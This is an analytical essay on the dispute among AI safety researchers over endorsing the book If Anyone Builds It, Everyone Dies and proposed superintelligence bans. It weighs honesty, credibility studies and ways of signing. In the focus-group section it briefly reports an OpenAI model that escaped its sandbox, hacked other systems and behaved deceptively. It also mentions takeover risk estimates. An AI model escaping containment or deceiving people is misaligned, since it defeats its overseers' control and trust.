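In one well-documented case from the dispute, people mistook a moderate for an opponent. MacAskill posted a short review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book on Twitter, where it had more than 100,000 views. He wrote that the risk of misaligned AI taking over was "enormously important" and that the book had disappointed him. He thought its central proposal was "extremely unlikely to happen", might do harm if governments implemented it badly, and distracted from concrete technical and governance measures, which he didn't list. He also argued that the book skipped the crucial period in which people would align an AI of roughly human ability, use it to help align a slightly stronger one, and so on up to superintelligence.

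From this, Bensinger inferred that MacAskill wanted the world to press ahead. In a public reply he wrote that, as far as he could tell, MacAskill was more or less calling on governments to "sit back and let it happen", thought that government monitoring of computing power was a bad idea, and trusted the companies to be careful. Bensinger took the sequence of ever stronger AIs for a plan to reach superintelligence as fast as possible. He gave little weight to the words "enormously important", later explaining that they might have been a polite way of describing a 1-in-10,000 risk that still ranked among the most serious facing society.

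Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, told Bensinger he was reading one paragraph by MacAskill too literally. In it, MacAskill quoted and rejected a line from the book about making it illegal for AI companies to carry on as they had been. Habryka said that this rejection, taken literally, implied a crazy worldview, but that MacAskill had probably meant to reject an immediate worldwide ban on AGI, enforced with crude rules such as forbidding anyone to own more than eight advanced chips.

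Shlegeris went further in a private conversation that Bensinger later published. He said he had first taken Bensinger's description for a "ridiculous straw man" and suspected dishonesty or sloppy rhetoric, but then decided that Bensinger was confused. As he understood MacAskill, he said, MacAskill found the situation pretty scary, put the chance of an AI takeover at maybe 5 percent, considered the companies reckless and incompetent about that risk, and thought rushing to superintelligence would be extremely dangerous. He also said that people at MIRI often hear "this will probably be fine because of some feature of the world" as "my plan guarantees that this will be fine", and that they tended to answer what they suspected a critic was signalling when they should have answered what the critic had written.

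Bensinger conceded that he had been too confident in his guess and had relied on an old impression of MacAskill as unconcerned about near-term catastrophes. He added a correction at the top of his post, with an apology in case he had misunderstood. He also said he should have set out a series of dilemmas and asked MacAskill to choose, instead of publishing a best guess.

They never agreed about whether the review itself was misleading. Bensinger still thought most readers would shift their views in the same direction as he had, and that hardly anyone would conclude that MacAskill considered the companies reckless. He called MacAskill "cagey or spin-y" and said a few words would have prevented the misunderstanding. Shlegeris disagreed. He had asked several AI models to compare Bensinger's summary with the review, and their responses, based on the review alone, described the summary as inaccurate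 and unfair. MacAskill denied trying to be cagey but accepted that he had worded the sentence about computing power poorly. He had some sympathy for the complaint that the review lacked the right mood, since many readers wouldn't know his broader views.

Bensinger made false claims about MacAskill, but he presented them as guesses and withdrew them when people corrected him. MacAskill's case is less clear. The models' verdict suggests that an attentive reader could work out roughly where he stood, but most people who saw the review probably didn't read it that closely. His own remark about readers who don't know him is better evidence that he could have foreseen the mistake, and he could have avoided it by adding a sentence. He corrected it in a long forum comment that almost certainly reached far fewer people than the review.

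Bensinger is only one reader, and he already expected MacAskill to be an optimist, so his misreading can't show how often this happens. But he follows this debate for a living, and he still thought MacAskill was asking governments to do nothing, although MacAskill favours government monitoring of computing power and wants the option of slowing AI down later. A busy legislative aide who read the same review would have had less background knowledge for interpreting it.

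### Argument and campaign

Another LessWrong commenter, Taymon Beal, who hadn't yet finished the book, tentatively attributed the bitterness of the quarrel to the book's two roles. Yudkowsky and Soares were both offering arguments for other people to test and trying to push the worldwide debate about AI in a particular direction.

People who treat Yudkowsky and Soares's book as an argument expect it to answer the strongest objections, and they welcome anyone who finds a flaw. When the book's defenders reply that critics should be slower to criticise, these readers conclude that the defenders have stopped thinking and are just supporting their side. Other people treat the book as a campaign, and notice that most readers badly want to hear that nothing costly is necessary. They think that if a critic offers the public a carefully hedged message, the public will remember only that experts disagree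 and that everyone can carry on as before. Most of the critics think some costly action is necessary, so by their own standards they will have left the public with a less accurate picture. People who hold this view conclude that the critics are naive or don't care.

Beal's account also makes sense of the disagreement over signatures. A signature is both a kind of testimony, in which the signer vouches for a text, and a kind of vote, which other people count. Greenblatt was asking whether he could truthfully vouch for the book, and Soares was asking why so many people who wanted the race to stop were not saying so publicly. In the example of the 100 researchers, readers who take signatures as votes learn the most if the moderates sign, while readers who take them as testimony to the book's thesis learn the most if the moderates abstain.

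The campaigners' argument shows that a critic can mislead the public with a true but soothing message, but not that moderates may overstate their confidence to correct for this, a limit Beal didn't spell out. Moderates who did so would be saying something false and hoping that listeners discount it by the right amount.

### Pressure to agree in public

MacAskill noticed people on Twitter saying that everyone worried about AI should be "uniting rather than disagreeing", and called this a bad road to go down. Raemon had come close to this at the end of *The title is reasonable*, when he asked readers to disagree where appropriate, but not to distance themselves awkwardly from the book over differences that didn't really matter.

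Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, objected that Raemon was confusing support for a cause with agreement about facts. Nesov was happy to endorse policies and causes closely associated with claims Nesov thought false, but refused to tone down disagreement about the claims themselves, since small errors add up and a group can stop noticing whole lines of thought. Nesov also disliked that the book's title ties support for the cause to a factual claim, because people who recommend the book must either add a caveat or seem to affirm that everyone dies. As a small protest, Nesov abbreviated the title to IABI, which leaves off "Everyone Dies".

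Raemon soon gave ground, saying he had written the passage at five in the morning and was thinking of removing it until he could put it better. When someone else suggested that the rationalist community, which grew up around LessWrong, undermines itself by failing to cooperate, Raemon said he didn't want to use that idea to put moral pressure on people. Yudkowsky and Soares had chosen a title that many potential allies couldn't accept, and he didn't want to press people to support the campaign if they thought it was wrong. He did hope that people would check, for the sake of their own integrity, whether they were holding back for reasons they would defend on reflection.

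Raemon had advised people who saw a false claim spreading to write up what they thought was true. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted this would help, because sensational claims travel further and few people would read the correction. He thought anyone who cared about how the group reasons should treat the bias towards sensational claims as an emergency, and that the book had made it worse. Raemon replied that he could think of about five people in the field who had plausibly done real damage by being sensational, and a couple of hundred who had done damage by not wanting to sound weird. Greenblatt objected that Raemon was answering one problem by pointing at another. Raemon's tally was also a guess, and it leaves out how many people each of the five had reached.

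If Shah is right, a duty to correct false inferences is hard to fulfil, because the correction may never reach the people who made the mistake. Signers would then have more reason to consider, before signing, how others will present their signatures.

In 2026 the same argument returned, but this time Bensinger was the one who wouldn't unite. He accused Anthropic of leaving the public with a false picture even when its leaders had said alarming things somewhere. He argued that the company should be judged by whether its average statement, weighted by how visible the company tried to make it, would inform someone who knew nothing about the danger. He mentioned that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had given a 25 percent chance that things would go "really, really badly", and objected that hardly anyone outside the field knows what that means.

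A critic worried that MIRI would use any support it gained to attack other safety advocates. Bensinger answered that effective altruism's habit of defending its own against criticism had not served it well, and that self-censorship makes it harder for governments and companies to see what is happening. He also had to apologise again, because he had sarcastically mixed his own criticisms into a summary of the views of Amodei and people around the funder Open Philanthropy. He admitted that this was sloppy and needlessly confusing.

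MacAskill and Bensinger disagree about the size of the risk and about a ban, but both refuse to keep quiet for the sake of unity. The honesty standards support them on this. A moderate who calls for a ban alongside people who think disaster is nearly certain must be free to say afterwards, "I signed, and I think the book is wrong about the odds." If the coalition treats saying this as disloyal, its members can't correct the impression that they all think disaster is nearly certain. A moderate who knew this before signing could foresee helping to mislead the public.

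### Three requests for support

The standards lead to different answers for different people. A little-known researcher who puts the risk at 20 percent and wants a prohibition can sign the October statement without asserting anything false, and few readers will draw any conclusion about them in particular. They therefore have no honesty-based reason to refuse. Refusing is also unlikely to deceive anyone, because nobody will look for their name.

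However, if a publisher asks a well-known researcher with the same estimate to endorse *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, unqualified praise would suggest agreement with the title, so the endorsement has to include the disagreement. Shlegeris did this in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, where he recommends the book and rejects its thesis in the same passage. At least one summary of his review, in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, keeps the disagreement, including both his praise and his view that changes in the world before superintelligence arrives might alter the outcome.

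The duty to avoid foreseeable mistakes is most demanding for someone who criticises the book in front of a large audience, as MacAskill did. The public already roughly divides the debate into people who want to stop AI and people who don't, and tends to put critics of the first group in the second. A critic who wants governments to be able to slow AI down but doesn't say so can expect to be counted among those who want governments to do nothing.

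## How an endorsement affects later credibility and policy

A researcher can lose influence by endorsing a ban, even if the endorsement is honest. This could happen in at least four ways, each of which would have visible signs.

| What could go wrong | What people would observe |
| --- | --- |
| A weak argument discredits sound ones | Readers who reject "everyone dies" also stop believing milder claims about AI risk |
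| An alarming forecast fails, or nobody can check it | Trust in AI safety experts falls as years pass without a disaster |
| Experts come to look like campaigners | People trust a researcher's technical statements less after learning that the researcher backed a ban |
| The message drives potential allies away | Donors, officials or scientists who share the worry refuse to help and blame the message |

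Comparing people who signed the October statement with people who endorsed the book would help show whether any loss of trust comes from backing a weak argument or from looking like a campaigner. If the weak argument is the problem, the book's endorsers should lose trust but the statement's signers shouldn't, because the statement doesn't claim that everyone will die. If looking like a campaigner is the problem, both groups should lose trust. Nobody in the dispute had made this comparison. The participants had anecdotes, and the relevant experiments are mostly about other subjects, such as climate change.

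### Claims that are easy to attack

Neel Nanda complained that calling something more than 98 percent likely is much easier to attack than calling it more than 20 percent likely. In the comments on *The title is reasonable*, he used as an example the claim that most AI minds people might build wouldn't care about humans. He thought this could be true or false, since today's language models are strange but much of their strangeness centres on human concepts.

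Some arithmetic supports him. If a disaster requires five steps in sequence, an estimate of 98 percent requires the steps to average about 99.6 percent each, so a critic can refute it by showing that one step is only 95 percent likely. An estimate of 20 percent requires an average of only about 72 percent.

Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that their argument rests on several separate reasons rather than a single chain. Raemon liked that the book gives several reasons to expect a badly understood superintelligence to kill everyone, so a reader who rejects three of them still has to answer the fourth. If four independent reasons each had a 60 percent chance of being enough, the chance that at least one was enough would be about 97 percent, and disproving one would only reduce it to about 94. But the reasons are probably not independent, because all four would fail if the AI really cared about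 people.

This settles which claim is easier to defend, but not how readers react. Nanda still thought the book was probably good on balance. Readers who know less about the field might reject the milder claim along with the strong one, but he had no evidence about how many do.

Moderate claims can also damage credibility. A commenter on the essay on courage that MIRI published warned that people learn to ignore anyone who asks for attention because a very unlikely disaster would be enormous. The commenter said that readers of blogs critical of effective altruism often believed its supporters argued this way and thought less of them for it. Soares agreed that such arguments do a lot of damage. A 20 percent risk isn't tiny, but a researcher who talks mainly about uncertainty could make it sound tiny.

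A Harvard event in March 2026 is the closest thing to a test on an audience. Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on the book, and Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The two men surveyed the audience and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. They could match before-and-after answers for 89 of the roughly 180 people in the room. Those 89 people's average estimate of the risk from largely unimpeded AI development rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

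If a speaker's near-certainty made newcomers dismiss the subject, some of their estimates should have fallen. But they had chosen to attend a talk about AI extinction, and they may have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard. Another 40 people completed only the first survey, and some may have left unconvinced. No comparison group heard a speaker with a 20 percent estimate, so the rise doesn't show that near-certainty persuades people better than a moderate estimate would. The survey also didn't measure whether people trusted Soares more or less afterwards.

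### Whether giving a range loses trust

A researcher with a moderate risk estimate might avoid stating a range such as "10 to 30 percent" for fear of sounding unsure. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) tested how people react to admitted uncertainty. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text containing a figure for British unemployment, the number of tigers in India, or the rise in global temperature. One group saw only the figure. Another also saw a numerical range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 for an estimate of 1,484,000 unemployed people. A third group read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

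The vague wording reduced trust in the figure by 0.75 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread around the average), a large drop, and trust in the report's writers by 0.28. The numerical range reduced trust in the figure by only 0.17, which could have been chance, and had no measurable effect on trust in the writers. In a second experiment, the vague wording again reduced trust in the figure, but it did not reduce trust in the source. Doubling the width of the range made no significant difference.

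Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same in a study of COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 participants. Giving a range reduced trust in the number slightly at most and didn't affect trust in the source.

These experiments are encouraging for moderates, but they concerned present facts that someone could in principle count. People react differently to uncertainty about the future, and earlier research has found that they generally dislike it when making decisions. The unemployment range also extended only about 5 percent on either side of the estimate, while the top of a 10 to 30 percent range is three times the bottom. Still, the results don't support the idea that experts must sound certain to keep the public's trust.

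### Forecasts that don't come true

The book's thesis is about what happens if somebody builds superintelligence, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know when that will happen, so a year without catastrophe doesn't refute it. But people who remember the message as "AI is about to kill us all" will think it was wrong, and may blame everyone who seemed to agree.

How much credibility a moderate would lose depends on which risk estimate the public remembers. Suppose a listener gives equal weight to two experts, one who puts the chance of disaster by 2035 at 95 percent and one who puts it at 20 percent. If no disaster happens by then, the listener's weight on the first expert should fall from 50 percent to about 6 under Bayes' rule, because the first expert gave that outcome a 5 percent chance and the second gave it 80 percent. If the listener were instead comparing the 20 percent expert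 with a sceptic at 1 percent, the weight on the moderate would fall only from 50 percent to about 45.

A decade without an AI disaster would therefore do little harm to moderates' credibility if listeners remember their risk estimates. But if listeners remember only that moderates signed alongside people who were almost certain of disaster, moderates could lose nearly as much credibility as those people. Lost credibility would also be hard to regain, because nobody would survive to acknowledge a correct prediction of extinction, and a ban that prevented a disaster would look to a sceptic like a false alarm.

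Soares worried that milder warnings also use up credibility. He thought advocates who brief politicians only about AI-assisted biological weapons may exasperate them a year later by returning to say that everyone is on track to die. There is little evidence for either version of this worry. The experiments on expert credibility did not test how people react when a forecast fails.

There is some evidence that smaller incidents can make alarming forecasts more believable. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026, in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages about AI. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script replaced the warnings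 with an account of an OpenAI model that escaped its sandbox, an isolated testing environment, then hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, which involved the AI platform Hugging Face, and many were horrified. Participants no longer treated future catastrophe as implausible fearmongering.

Engagious changed other parts of the script too, including an open admission that the risks sound like science fiction, and its findings include no scores or group sizes. The incident probably made a difference, but perhaps a smaller one than the firm suggests. In the first round, participants had already supported six proposed safeguards, including government testing of AI systems, reports of dangerous incidents and a compulsory "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. None of the six was a ban on superintelligence, but the result weakens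 the claim that people must expect extinction before they will accept regulation.

### Experts who look like campaigners

Environmental scientists have debated for years whether activism damages their credibility. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism* describes one side's fear that activism would do more harm than good by damaging the reputation for impartiality that gives scientists unusual influence.

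In 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested whether advocacy hurts a scientist's credibility. More than 1,200 American adults each read the biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one Facebook post by him. The posts covered six levels of advocacy, from a report of carbon dioxide levels to a call for a specific policy, as Kotcher's team describe in Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests*. Participants found Wilson as credible when he called for limits on emissions from coal power plants as when he described new evidence. His credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear power plants, and then only slightly.

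In The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, a member of the team took this as a reason to be more careful with specific, unpopular policies. Conservatives found Wilson less credible whether or not he advocated anything. The experiment tested a single post by one invented man and did not cover rallies, newspaper articles or hostile press coverage. Simon Donner, a scientist at the University of British Columbia, welcomed the results but warned colleagues not to mistake them for "a green light", according to *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017).

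Party politics seems to damage scientists' credibility far more. In 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) tested the effect on 4,260 Americans the following summer. A random half read about the endorsement, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design. Among Trump supporters, reading about the endorsement reduced trust in *Nature*'s knowledge by 0.85 standard deviations and trust in its impartiality by 0.63. Participants could also request articles about how well vaccines worked against new variants. Reading about the endorsement reduced the share of Trump supporters who requested *Nature*'s article from 37 to 23 percent.

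The endorsement also lowered Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general, including those who had endorsed nobody, by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations. Biden supporters' trust in *Nature* rose slightly, but by much less than Trump supporters' trust in it fell. The endorsement did little to change opinions of either candidate.

Zhang found that Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement by *Nature* very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were already sure the journal had made one. Soares would surprise almost nobody by calling for a ban, so he risks little trust by doing so. A professor known for careful technical work risks much more, but people would also learn something new from the professor's signature, which is why campaigners want it.

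Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024), in *Politicized Scientists*, found a similar penalty when members of the public and 135 journalists rated invented academic profiles. Raters found politically neutral scientists the most credible, and credibility fell steadily as a scientist's posts became more partisan, whether left or right.

These findings suggest that the October statement is safer to endorse than the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The statement makes a specific demand, but polls suggest it is a popular one, and the signers came from both left and right. The statement resembles Wilson's post about coal. The Act's sponsors are both on the left, so endorsing it could look partisan to conservatives even if the researcher cares only about safety. But the researcher would be endorsing a policy rather than a candidate, which would probably damage credibility less than *Nature*'s endorsement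 did.

Endorsements may not persuade the public either. Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025, *Out of the labs and into the streets*) showed 2,856 Americans descriptions of an environmental scientist who endorsed or joined a protest, and this did not reduce support for oil and gas drilling. But people who want researchers to back a ban also want worried politicians to learn how many experts share their concern. An experiment on whether one endorsement changes a stranger's opinion can't measure that effect.

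### Allies the message drives away

In 2024, MacAskill failed to persuade a potential ally to start funding AI safety. The person took the risk of AI takeover very seriously and had enough money to double philanthropic spending on the field. The conversation failed because the potential donor thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, was sure that would never happen, and was annoyed at hearing an idea they considered dumb. MacAskill guessed that a 2023 article by Yudkowsky in *TIME* was a large part of the reason.

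This conversation may have driven away an ally, and the potential loss was very large. But it is only one conversation, and MacAskill was guessing about the cause. By his account, the donor objected to the demand for a halt, not to Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk. If so, demanding a ban without giving a probability might have annoyed the donor just as much.

The same article also won over John Sherman, who had worked in television and video for decades and said he "didn't know anything about AI" until he came across it, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. He now leads the AI Risk Network and a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to the public. But he also became a liability for the Center for AI Safety, which hired him to run public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips emerged in which he said that the proper reaction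 to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the words, and the Center had to distance itself from them in public.

Soares had more encouraging evidence about allies. Before he and Yudkowsky published their book, they asked about seven national security professionals to read it. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. They also approached well-known people, such as the economist Ben Bernanke, through loose personal connections, and most of those who replied gave solid endorsements. A friend of Soares who had helped draft SB 1047 and thought his blunt approach was wrong said the endorsements were slightly at odds with what the friend had expected people in Washington to accept.

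The praise shows that a frank book about extinction doesn't repel everyone in national security, but it shows less about the public as a whole. Soares reported that famous people he emailed without an introduction rarely answered. Most people who work in AI declined to comment, he said, as did most elected officials, though some praised the book privately. He published these results while asking readers to order the book. An endorser may think the subject important without sharing the book's confidence, and nobody tested whether a milder version would have drawn more praise from a similar group.

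### The quarrel over SB 1047

In the comments under Soares's essay, Shlegeris doubted that bluntness would have helped SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill. He argued that a stronger version would have been easier to attack and less likely to pass. He couldn't see which opponents would have supported a stronger bill, and thought the AI companies and venture capitalists who had lobbied against the original surely wouldn't have.

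Soares said he had wanted the bill's drafters to name a looming danger that scientists and industry leaders had described, and to design the law around preventing extinction, rather than add a few more restrictions to the same bill. He recalled telling them that this would make the bill less likely to pass but would improve the public conversation, though he admitted that hindsight might have changed his memory. He and Shlegeris therefore disagreed less about whether an explicit bill would have become law than about how to judge it.

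Soares considered the bill somewhere between neutral and quite bad. He argued that Senator Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance had come to see AI safety laws as an attack on a promising industry. He also thought the drafters had led everyone else to believe that annual safety reports could more or less deal with the problem. Shlegeris thought the bill would have helped reduce the risk of AI takeover, though it fell far short of what they both wanted.

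They also disagreed about why Washington had become more receptive since then. Shlegeris attributed this almost entirely to AI getting better. Soares replied that congressional staff had been receptive when he began meeting them in summer 2023, and that he had dinner with the elected official who feared extinction in late 2024, before the Chinese company DeepSeek's models drew attention in Washington. He gave some of the credit to people who had presented politicians with blunt arguments and demonstrations of AI misbehaviour.

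One vetoed bill isn't enough evidence to show whether naming extinction drives legislators away. If it does, we would expect some who supported the real bill to have opposed an explicit one, but no explicit bill came before them. Even the friend who was impressed by the book's endorsements wasn't convinced. Being blunt might have failed in 2023 even if it worked in 2025.

### Whether extreme advocates help moderates

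Raemon suggested that moderates could welcome the book even if they think it is wrong, because political movements often have an extreme wing that makes the others look reasonable. He compared Yudkowsky to the bad cop in a police interview. Researchers use the term "radical flank effect" for a change in support for a movement's moderates caused by its more extreme members. The effect can also be negative, if the public decides that the moderates are extremists too.

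Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this effect in two experiments with 2,772 participants. Participants read about one group in the animal rights or climate movement, then about a second, moderate group in the same movement. Only the description of the first group varied. Its agenda was either moderate or extreme (for example, phasing out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years, or ending all use of them within a year). Its tactics were either peaceful or radical, such as damaging property and throwing stones at company employees' cars.

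When the first group used radical tactics, average support for the moderate group rose from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal rights experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2, on a different scale, in the climate experiment. Both gains are small, about 0.14 standard deviations. An extreme agenda without radical tactics did not increase support for the moderates in either experiment. It sharply reduced support for the group that held it, from 4.46 to 2.53 in the animal rights experiment.

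Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide halt, which most people would call an extreme agenda, but they pursue it with a book, interviews and peaceful protest. These results suggest that moderates shouldn't expect much help from them. However, neither experiment tested the effect of an extreme prediction, such as that everyone will die, which isn't quite the same as an extreme agenda.

The effect also depends on people seeing two separate groups. In Raemon's example, the moderate tells a politician, "Well, I dunno about that guy", and then asks for something less than a total shutdown. The moderate benefits from Yudkowsky by disagreeing with him. The argument gives moderates a reason to be glad that the book exists, but only a weak reason to endorse it. Simpson and colleagues expected the benefit to shrink, and possibly reverse, if opponents convinced the public that moderates and radicals were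 closely aligned. They also noted that their participants read about the two groups one after the other, which probably made the contrast stronger than in real life.

Real protests give weaker evidence for the same pattern. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) examined Just Stop Oil, a group that disrupted London's M25 motorway. Britons who became more aware of the group after that campaign tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate organisation, and to support it more. Overall support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. Something else could have caused the rise, because protests can't be randomly assigned. People who had little sympathy for moderate climate groups at the start tended to become less supportive of climate policy.

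Disruptive protest seems to damage the public standing of the activists who carry it out. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports two studies, of 178 Australian psychology students and 511 people in Britain, in which participants read about either a peaceful rally or activists who blockaded and spray-painted property. The researchers concluded that extreme tactics can alienate the public from the activists, but they found no evidence that these tactics reduce support for the wider cause.

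### What 2026 showed

Many Americans were worried about extinction from AI long before the book. In a July 2023 poll of 1,001 US voters, 70 percent agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence calling extinction risk a global priority. The polling quoted in support of the October statement therefore can't show that the book changed opinion. Showing that would require asking similar people the same question before and after September 2025.

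People can also agree with a pollster without caring enough to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI, on six themes, with 1,063 Americans in October 2025, a month after the book came out. Participants saw the messages in sets of four and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups.

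The test only ranked messages against one another, so a message could rank below one about children and still persuade people. It compared extinction with other subjects, not near-certainty of extinction with a moderate estimate. Trippenbach and colleagues also favoured concrete messages before they ran the test, and argued that reminders of death make people defensive. Still, the result counts against the hope that stating the extinction risk more boldly will, by itself, create a mass movement.

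The movement was still small in spring 2026. In March, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people protested against the AI race outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, with Soares among the speakers. Transformer argued that advocates needed a broader coalition, including parents and people worried about jobs or local data centres. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First thought that rich men in technology talking about extinction would never bring out hundreds of protesters. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, feared that a badly run popular movement could ruin what he saw as the field's greatest strengths, its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation.

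An extreme example of what Leicht feared came in April, when somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly written about existential risk from AI and posted in an online group run by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt. PauseAI condemned the attack. One person's alleged crime can't show that warnings about extinction cause violence, and Transformer pointed out that decades of climate activism had not produced the violence one might expect if such warnings did. But the attack made it easier for opponents to associate peaceful advocates with violence.

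The book's supporters can point to Bernie Sanders, who met Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI's offices in February 2026 and introduced the bill to ban superintelligence in September. Their bluntness may well have helped, but MIRI wasn't his only source, since his data centre bill in March quoted the October statement. Soares had wanted an explicit law of this kind in place of SB 1047, though he thought it would be unlikely to pass. Reporters thought the same of Sanders's ban, and after a few months it is too early to judge whether it has improved the conversation.

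Shlegeris had wanted more people to read the book, but later concluded that it had affected public perception of AI risk much less than *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others about how AI might escape human control. He wasn't confident about this, and admitted that he might not have said so publicly if Yudkowsky's behaviour hadn't recently angered him. Someone at MIRI agreed that *AI 2027* had had more visible impact so far, but expected the book to gain influence through continuing sales and university courses.

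The biggest surge of attention that year came after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. His post reached a huge audience, but that doesn't show it changed people's minds. His warning was news largely because he had worked at one of the companies he was accusing, so claims of near-certain catastrophe can't explain much of the attention. Newspapers also presented his former colleague Evan Hubinger's estimate as alarming, although it is close to the bottom of the moderate range.

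## Choosing how to state a position

People in the dispute have used or proposed six ways for researchers to reply when asked to back a ban.

| Form | What the researcher asserts | How strangers are likely to take it | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signature without comment | Only what the text contains | Agreement with the organisers and the other signers | Other people decide what the signature means |
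| Signature with published caveats | The text, with stated reservations | Support for the demand, if they see the caveats | Many readers see only the name |
| Promise to sign if enough colleagues do | Agreement with the text, told privately to an organiser | Nothing, until the names appear | Enough colleagues may never come forward |
| Support for a ban while rejecting near-certainty | "I want a ban, and I don't think disaster is nearly certain" | Whichever half they expected to hear | Criticism from both sides |
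| A weaker statement of one's own | Exactly what the researcher believes | One person's opinion | Few people read or repeat it |
| Abstaining with reasons | The reasons | Opposition to any ban, or lack of worry | Suspicion from colleagues who signed |

### Signing without comment

Signing a statement without comment takes the least effort but leaves the most room for others to interpret the signer's position. Tegmark wrote on LessWrong that he thought people in AI safety had split into two camps, one that wants its own company or country to build superintelligence first and one that wants nobody to race. Members of both had signed the 2023 extinction statement. He was pleased that the October statement separated them, and said that making the public aware of the split was a key goal.

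A moderate who signs without comment therefore joins one of the two sides Tegmark defines. Several commenters disliked this division. One wanted people to try for global coordination but also prepare for a world that rushes ahead, and thought a relatively responsible developer shouldn't stop alone. This commenter was annoyed that Tegmark didn't seem to understand that position.

Organisers also keep campaigning after they have the signatures. One signer soon saw an announcement email with the line "Let's take our future back from Big Tech" and thought its populism might put off undecided people at large technology companies.

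Signers can also change their minds. One safety researcher who had signed the 2023 pause letter said two years later that it now seemed a bit premature. A writer of the 19 September post replied that the extinction statement, also from 2023, had aged well and was probably more useful in 2025 than when it came out. Unlike the extinction statement, the pause letter called for action at a particular time. The October statement falls between them because it calls for a ban but sets no date. A researcher who thinks a ban should wait for stronger evidence could still come to regret signing it.

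### Signing with caveats

The website for *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement by AI company employees, included comments from signers. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy on 28 July, when the statement had 1,134 signers, 70 of whom (about 6 percent) had left a public comment.

Some of the comments are close to objections. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form tools for slowing AI should take and hoped they would not be "expansive or excessive". Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberately pacing AI development could do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than one made in a crisis. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement "a bit" conflicted because he distrusted what governments might do with such powerful technology. Joe Carlsmith of Anthropic just linked to an essay setting out his views in detail.

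Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, expressed a view a moderate might hold. He thought good outcomes were the most likely, but that the risk of catastrophic ones was high enough to take seriously. On the same list, Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic called the industry's effort to build things smarter than humans "insane and suicidal". Readers of the comments could see that the signers held very different views.

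The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported Achiam's and Sawyer's reservations and pointed out that signing didn't mean agreement. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to sign with caveats, but it is only one article, and the caveats were easy to find because they were on the same site as the names. A caveat on the signer's own blog would probably have gone unnoticed. Signers could ask the organisers to print their caveats, or send them to reporters on the day the statement comes out.

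The Decoder wrote in a subheading that the signers "don't actually agree with each other", which also hurts the campaigners by making the statement look weaker than a bare list of names would.

### Promising to sign if others do

Tegmark invited company employees who feared the consequences of signing to email him a promise to sign if a certain number of colleagues did, such as five or ten. Mateusz Bagiński and Samuel Buteau, who wrote the 19 September post and then circulated their own pro-ban statement, suggested the same arrangement and added that people could name particular colleagues whose signatures they wanted to see first.

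Conditional promises to sign a statement work much better if an organiser collects them privately. Suppose ten colleagues agree with a text, and each will sign once five others have. If they all wait for names to appear in public, nobody signs. An organiser who holds all ten promises can see that everyone's condition would be met if all ten signed, and can publish the names together.

Waiting for others to sign publicly can also fail when people differ in courage. Suppose one colleague will sign alone, the next needs one other signature, the next needs two, and so on up to nine. Each signature brings in another until all ten have signed. But if the colleague who needed one signature decides to wait for two, only the first colleague signs. A private organiser would still get all ten, because each would be signing alongside nine others.

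The researcher has to trust the organiser with a secret that could cause trouble at work. The public also learns nothing from the promise until enough people make it, which may never happen. Outsiders can't tell how many people accepted Tegmark's offer.

The July 2026 statement reduced the same fear in two other ways. It had more than a thousand signers soon after the announcement, so hardly anyone had to take the position alone, and people could sign anonymously. As of 28 July, 267 of the 1,134 signers had done so. Anonymous signers add to the total, but readers can't ask them what they meant.

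### Backing a ban without the prediction

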